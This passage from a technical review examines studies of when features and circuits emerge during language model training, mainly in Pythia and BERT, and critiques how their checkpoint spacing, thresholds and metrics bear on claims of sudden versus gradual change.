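Ge and colleagues provide the most detailed record of individual features. They trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B at 32 checkpoints. They measure how present a feature is at each checkpoint by dividing its decoder norm there by that feature's maximum norm.

Most features fall into two groups. Initialization features exist in the untrained network and, after a brief early drop, slowly fade. Emergent features mostly start to form around step 1,000 and peak at many different points afterwards. Pythia's checkpoints are sparse around that step, so these features could start to form anywhere from about 1 billion to 4 billion tokens into training.

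Features that start forming together may still rise slowly. Ge and colleagues measured how long each feature took to go from its first appearance to its peak. The times varied considerably, and they concluded that some features form abruptly and others gradually. But time to peak is a rough measure of steepness. A feature that is absent at step 512, reaches 90% of its maximum by step 2,000 and then rises slowly to its peak at step 127,000 would count as very slow, although most of its rise took less than 1,500 steps.

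The plots can also make slow rises look fast, because they space the checkpoints evenly even though the number of training steps between them varies. A rise that spans two gaps between checkpoints covers about 1,500 steps if it starts at step 512, but about 27,000 near the end of training. A late feature can therefore look as steep as an early one even if it took about 18 times as long to rise.

Most features lasted once they formed. Ge and colleagues found that most features had a norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later. If the 60% is a share of all 32, a typical emergent feature must have appeared by step 2,000 and stayed for almost the whole run.

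The evidence that complex features come later is weaker. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (simple) to 5 (complex). The ratings correlated at 0.31 with when each feature peaked, so they explained only about 10% of the variation in peak time. A comparison of three types of feature in Pythia-6.9B is more convincing because it defines the types by simple rules rather than ratings. The 230 features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000. The 827 induction features, which fire when a sequence repeats, and the 822 features that depend on broader context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

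Ge and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each feature in Pythia-160M contributed to performance on three tasks. One was verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns became important first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk" or detect where they end. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different times. Across checkpoints, removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted performance on each task, and keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it.

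These features matter for the tasks, but the results don't show that the birth of any one feature caused an improvement, since the rest of the network was changing too. Ranking features by their average contribution over all checkpoints also makes short-lived features easy to miss.

### The two proposed phases

Training loss falls fastest before step 1,000, when few emergent features exist. Ge and colleagues propose that the network first learns simple statistics, such as how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which, and only then starts to build features. They call these stages the statistical learning phase and the feature learning phase.

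To test this, they measured how far the model's predictions were from the true frequencies of single tokens and of pairs:

D = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

P is the model's distribution and Q is the true one. If two tokens are equally common but the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, D is 0.37 nats, whereas D would be zero if the model gave each 0.5. For both single tokens and pairs, D fell quickly to a low value early in training.

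A low D shows that the model has learned these statistics, but it could have learned other things as well. The training loss is better evidence that it had learned little else. Over the same period, the loss approached the lowest value a model could reach by matching these frequencies alone. A model that also made good use of longer context should have reached a lower loss.

They also estimated how many dimensions each feature has to itself:

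Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ( d̂ᵢ · dⱼ )²

In this formula, dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction and d̂ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The three spokes in the two-neuron example at the start each score 0.67, so their total is 2, the number of dimensions. If all three pointed the same way, each would score 0.33 and the total would be 1. In both Pythia models, the total fell and then rose around when most features started to form. In Pythia-160M it reached about 70% of the 768 dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the network compressing its initialization features to make room for new ones.

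The phases probably overlap more than their names suggest. The probe that He and colleagues used for subject number was close to perfect by step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, one of the two models that Ge and colleagues studied. In "keys to the cabinet", a table of token pairs could not have carried the plural from "keys" to the end of the phrase, so the network was already using longer context, whether or not it had a dedicated plural feature.

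### Subject features at 25 checkpoints

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, a preprint, asked when Pythia-12B developed features for academic subjects such as physics and law. "Emergence" has an unusual meaning in this study, which follows from the method:

1. They ran 26,074 multiple-choice exam questions through the finished model and kept the activation at the last token of each.
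2. They trained an SAE on these activations, with 512 entries and only one active at a time.
3. A language model named each entry after reading the ten questions that activated it most strongly. It then used the name to predict which of ten new questions would activate the entry.
4. They kept the entries whose names predicted well, and assigned them to subjects by comparing the entry's name with the subject's.
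5. They fed activations from other checkpoints into the same SAE and recorded the share of these entries that became active.

A concept counts as emerging when an entry from the final model's dictionary responds to an earlier model's activations. The checkpoints were at steps 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 256, 512, 1,000 and 5,000, then every 10,000 steps from 10,000 to 140,000, and at step 143,000.

| Period | Concepts active |
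|---|---|
| Up to step 1,000 | Under 3% |
| By step 5,000 | Up 19.4 percentage points |
| Steps 10,000 to 20,000 | Up 17.5 points |
| Steps 20,000 to 30,000 | Down 31.8 points |
| Steps 30,000 to 40,000 | Up 55.9 points |
| Step 143,000 | Over 99% |

Sawmya and colleagues conclude that features emerge at clear thresholds in time. But the largest increase happened between two checkpoints 10,000 steps (about 21 billion tokens) apart, so it could have been gradual. A fall before this increase also makes the date of onset depend on how it is defined. The first crossing of a low cutoff could come before the fall, but requiring the value to stay above the cutoff for a set period could move the onset to after it.

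A more basic problem is that the score can miss features in early models, such as a physics feature, because feature directions rotate during training and the final dictionary may not detect the earlier versions. Only one dictionary entry can be active per question, so the share of active concepts also depends on how much activations differ between questions. If an early model's activations are all alike, the same few entries will be active for nearly every question, even if there are weaker differences between subjects. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the fall after step 20,000 may occur because the features reorganise or learning temporarily slows. A change in the average activation could also cause it.

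The dates for individual subjects are also doubtful. Physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy had some active concepts from the first few steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business had none until about step 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest this is because formal and numerical language is common in the training text. But the SAE always activates one entry, even for an untrained network, so a little activity at the start is weak evidence of learning. Economics and business also share two of their three best-matching entries, so a few unshared entries must account for economics being in the early group and business in the late one.

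Sawmya and colleagues applied the same idea to layers. SAEs trained on layers 0 and 2 responded strongly to activations from the first layers, weakly to those from the middle layers, and more strongly again to those from layers near the output. They interpret this as early features returning at the end. It could also mean that the middle layers hold the same information in different directions.

To compare model sizes, researchers rotated the final activations of nine smaller Pythia models to fit those of the 12B model as closely as possible. Fewer than 5% of the concepts were active at 160 million parameters, compared with about 95% at 410 million. They suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to hold these concepts. If the activations came from the last layer, another possible explanation is the collapse that Godey and colleagues found there late in training in models with up to 160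 million parameters, which would leave most of the concepts inactive in this measurement. The jump is therefore poor evidence that the smaller models lacked the concepts.

### Three well-known cases of sudden change

Induction heads are the best-known example of sudden emergence in language models. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues (2022) reported that these heads form abruptly and early in training, at about the same time the model becomes much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

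Later work supports the early date. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), a preprint on three models with about a billion parameters each, finds that the induction circuit mostly forms in roughly the first 5,000 steps. After that, the number of heads that pass the preprint's threshold stays between 33 and 43. The preprint bases this threshold on a noise floor, which is how strongly heads attend to a random earlier token instead of the correct one. The noise floor changed little during training, so one threshold per model was enough.

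An early date doesn't show that a change was sudden, because 5,000 steps is long enough for a gradual rise. Howe's induction scores for Pythia are better evidence of a sudden change because they jump between neighbouring checkpoints, which at least sets an upper limit on how long the rise took.

In modular addition, mostly the test accuracy changed suddenly. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer performed the addition and then measured that mechanism during training. The internal measures improved before test accuracy jumped. The network was building its general method while it still relied on memorised answers, and later removed much of what it had memorised, in a phase the researchers call cleanup.

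The circuit also keeps changing after the jump. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026), a preprint, compared each network with its own final circuit, using 32 seeds for each of two tasks. Half of the change after the jump took a median of 350 steps, and 90% took a median of 1,250 to 1,850. These figures measure when the circuit settled rather than when it first worked.

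*Sudden Drops in the Loss* makes a stronger case for a sudden internal change, because the network's internal structure and its performance both changed abruptly. It followed three training runs of BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words. The paper measured internal structure by how well the attention heads linked each word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun, and performance by how accurately the model told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

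In all three runs, the internal score rose sharply and then levelled off, and grammatical accuracy began to rise sharply soon afterwards. Both changes happened during a steep drop in the loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. A BERT step in this study covers a sixteenth as many tokens as a Pythia step, so the drop would take about 1,250 to 1,900 Pythia steps. With Pythia's checkpoints, the two rises might have looked simultaneous.

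The onset rule picks the point where improvement accelerates most, so it would assign a date even to a gradual curve. Better evidence of a sudden change is that the breaks remained when the researchers used continuous scores, and when they plotted the results against the size of the network's weights instead of training steps.

They also tested whether the network needed the attention structure, by changing the training loss:

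loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive λ penalises the structure and a negative λ rewards it. With a positive λ throughout training, the model never made the usual jump in grammatical accuracy. This is much better evidence of a causal link than the order in which the structure and the jump appear, although the penalty also made it harder for attention heads to get information from useful neighbouring words. Rewarding the structure improved performance early in training but made the model worse later.

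Penalising the structure for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model for a while, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. The researchers suggest that the structure competes with another useful strategy, which appeared at around step 6,000 in models penalised throughout training. When a feature appears may therefore depend partly on what else the network could learn at the time.

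### Semantic roles: a case for gradual change

*Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion for circuits that handle the roles of words in an event. For example, the next word after "The courier delivered the package to the" should be a destination, such as "office", but after "The courier delivered the package with the" it should be an instrument, such as "truck". The paper traces the circuits for eight such roles, and its main results come from Pythia-1B.

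At each checkpoint, the study used gradients to select the 200 most important connections between attention heads and other components. It then used two rules to date a circuit's onset. A circuit counted as indispensable once removing it harmed performance at two or more consecutive checkpoints. For consolidation, the study combined the lists of the circuit's 20 most important components at neighbouring checkpoints. The circuit counted as consolidated once at least 60% of the components in the combined list appeared in both original lists, again at two or more checkpoints. Both rules require the change to persist, which is rare in this literature.

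| Role | Indispensable from step | Consolidated from step | Estimated turning point | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | Never | 50,000 | 10,000 | 128–10,000 |
| Instrument | 32 | 128 | 50,000 | 128–10,000 |
| Location | 128 | 128 | 10,000 | 128–10,000 |
| Time | 512 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 128–114,000 |

Aljaafari and colleagues estimate the turning point by fitting two straight lines to the share of importance held by the top components. They argue that the very wide intervals rule out a sudden transition, and they keep this conclusion in the version published at ACL in July 2026. But a wide interval only shows that the data don't determine where the turning point is. They calculated the intervals by resampling the checkpoints with replacement. With ten checkpoints, about 11% of resamples would leave out any particular pair, so the interval could extend two checkpoints beyond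 a perfectly abrupt jump, which late in training could be tens of thousands of steps. The estimate for instruments falls outside its interval.

Inserting an abrupt change into the series would be a better test. The smooth curves for the circuits' size and density support gradual restructuring, but the circuits' ability to do the task changed much less smoothly. For beneficiaries, it rose sharply at step 50,000, fell sharply and then partly recovered.

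The paper also concludes that circuits consolidate before they become indispensable to the network. But no circuit in the table with dates for both events did so. The earliest dates are also doubtful. By step 32, Pythia had seen only about 67 million tokens and could hardly have been good at the task, so removing a circuit would not have reduced its performance much.

### Agreement: fast learning, slow reorganisation

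*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* avoids some of these problems by measuring performance and mechanism separately. It followed verb agreement in ten training runs of Pythia-410M and one of Pythia-1B. At step 512, every model's accuracy was below 2%. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of the ten smaller models was 96.9%, and Pythia-1B's accuracy was 99.0%.

This jump is partly a result of how the researchers scored the models. They tested sentences in pairs, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both verbs right. At steps 256 and 512, the models always preferred the singular verb, so they were right on half of the sentences but almost none of the pairs. If the researchers had scored each sentence separately, accuracy would still have risen a lot, from about 50% to nearly 100% in at most 1,500 steps.

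To study the mechanism, the researchers measured G, the logarithm of the ratio of the right verb's probability to the wrong verb's. They replaced a component's output with its average and calculated the share of G that disappeared, which they call the component's necessity. In the final Pythia-1B, G was 3.48. Replacing the output of one head in layer 13 reduced it to 1.15, so the head's necessity was (3.48 − 1.15) / 3.48, or 67%. To measure sufficiency, they replaced the component's activation with the one from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number and measured how far the preference moved towards the other verb. A component's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

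They also ranked the neurons that were active at the subject and counted how many it took, starting from the top, to reach 50% on both measures. In Pythia-1B, the circuit changed a great deal after accuracy had settled:

| Step | Neurons needed | Score of the main early head (layer 15) | Score of the main late head (layer 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | Under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 12% |
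| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 67% |

The late head took over gradually, so its birth date depends heavily on the threshold. A 20% threshold dates it to step 8,000, and a 50% threshold to step 50,000. The number of neurons fell much faster, by 85% between steps 2,000 and 5,000. These counts are approximate because the researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them.

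The smaller models followed a similar pattern. At step 2,000, the ten models needed between 345 and 766 neurons, and all of them needed fewer at the end. The three most important heads were never exactly the same at both points, and the leading head changed in six runs.

Training loss also spiked in two runs. In one, the spike did not harm agreement, but none of the 12 neurons needed at step 50,000 were among the 30 needed at the end. In the other, agreement got much worse and the model had to relearn it. At the end it needed 255 neurons, including only one of the 35 from step 50,000. A researcher who tracked only agreement accuracy would have missed the change in the first run.

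The researchers suggest that the early, spread-out circuit acts as a scaffold for the smaller one that replaces it. Their experiments show that the replacement happens, but not that the later circuit depended on the earlier one.

### Which disagreements are real

| Study | What it measured | Network and checkpoints | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Single features | Pythia-160M and 6.9B, 32 checkpoints, 20 of them before step 10,000 | Most start near step 1,000, but some rise abruptly and others gradually |
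| Xu and colleagues | Single features | Mainly Pythia-410M, every checkpoint to step 22,000 and about every fifth afterwards | Mostly gradual |
| Sawmya and colleagues | Response of the final model's features to earlier activations | Pythia-12B, 25 checkpoints, mostly 10,000 steps apart | Large jumps and one fall |
| Olsson and colleagues | Attention heads and use of context | Language models of several sizes | Sudden |
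| Nanda and colleagues | A circuit and test accuracy | Small transformer learning modular addition | Gradual inside, sudden in accuracy |
| *Sudden Drops in the Loss* | Attention structure and grammatical accuracy | Three runs of BERT, up to step 300,000 | Two sudden changes, the internal one first |
| Aljaafari and colleagues | Circuits for semantic roles | Mainly Pythia-1B, from the first few dozen steps to the end | Gradual, but with a weak test for jumps |
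| *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* | A circuit and verb agreement | Pythia-1B and ten runs of Pythia-410M, six main checkpoints from step 2,000 | Fast learning, then slow reorganisation |

Several of these conflicts disappear once it is clear what each study measures. Ge and colleagues date most feature births to around step 1,000, while Sawmya and colleagues see their biggest rise after step 30,000. Both findings can hold because a feature can form at step 1,000 and take much longer to reach the direction that the final dictionary detects.

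The two grammar studies are also compatible. In BERT, the attention score rose sharply and soon levelled off, while the agreement circuit in Pythia kept changing for most of training. The BERT score measures how well the best heads track grammar, whichever heads those are, so it could stay the same even if one head replaced another.

Studies of neurons show a similar conflict. A 2025 study by Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80% of the neurons that matched across five GPT-2 models persisted between steps 100,000 and 300,000. Wilam instead tracked the thousands of neurons that respond most to each Python element, and found that these groups never settled. Wilam attributes the conflict to the studies having tracked different kinds of neurons.

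The timing of induction heads and induction features is harder to reconcile. The heads form within about the first 5,000 steps, but Ge and colleagues date most induction features to between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The heads may support copying in general, while features for particular kinds of repetition form later. Removing the few early induction features at step 5,000 would test this. If the model still copied well, the late features could not be necessary for copying.

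Studies seem to disagree about how early in training features form. Ge and colleagues propose that hardly any form before step 1,000, but Bayazit and colleagues found detectors for "-ists" and "woman" affecting verb agreement in Pythia-1B at around step 500. Some of these detectors may be initialization features that came into use during training, since an untrained network already distinguishes individual tokens. A crosscoder trained only on Pythia's 12 checkpoints up to step 1,000 could show whether new features also form in that period.

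The other real disagreement is about how quickly a typical feature rises. Xu and colleagues found mostly smooth growth, but their averaged score could hide jumps. Ge and colleagues found both fast and slow rises, but their measure, time to peak, can make a fast rise look slow. Neither study reports how many features complete most of their rise between two neighbouring checkpoints. Counting these features across all 154 Pythia checkpoints, with the same continuous score for every feature, would be the most direct way to settle the disagreement.
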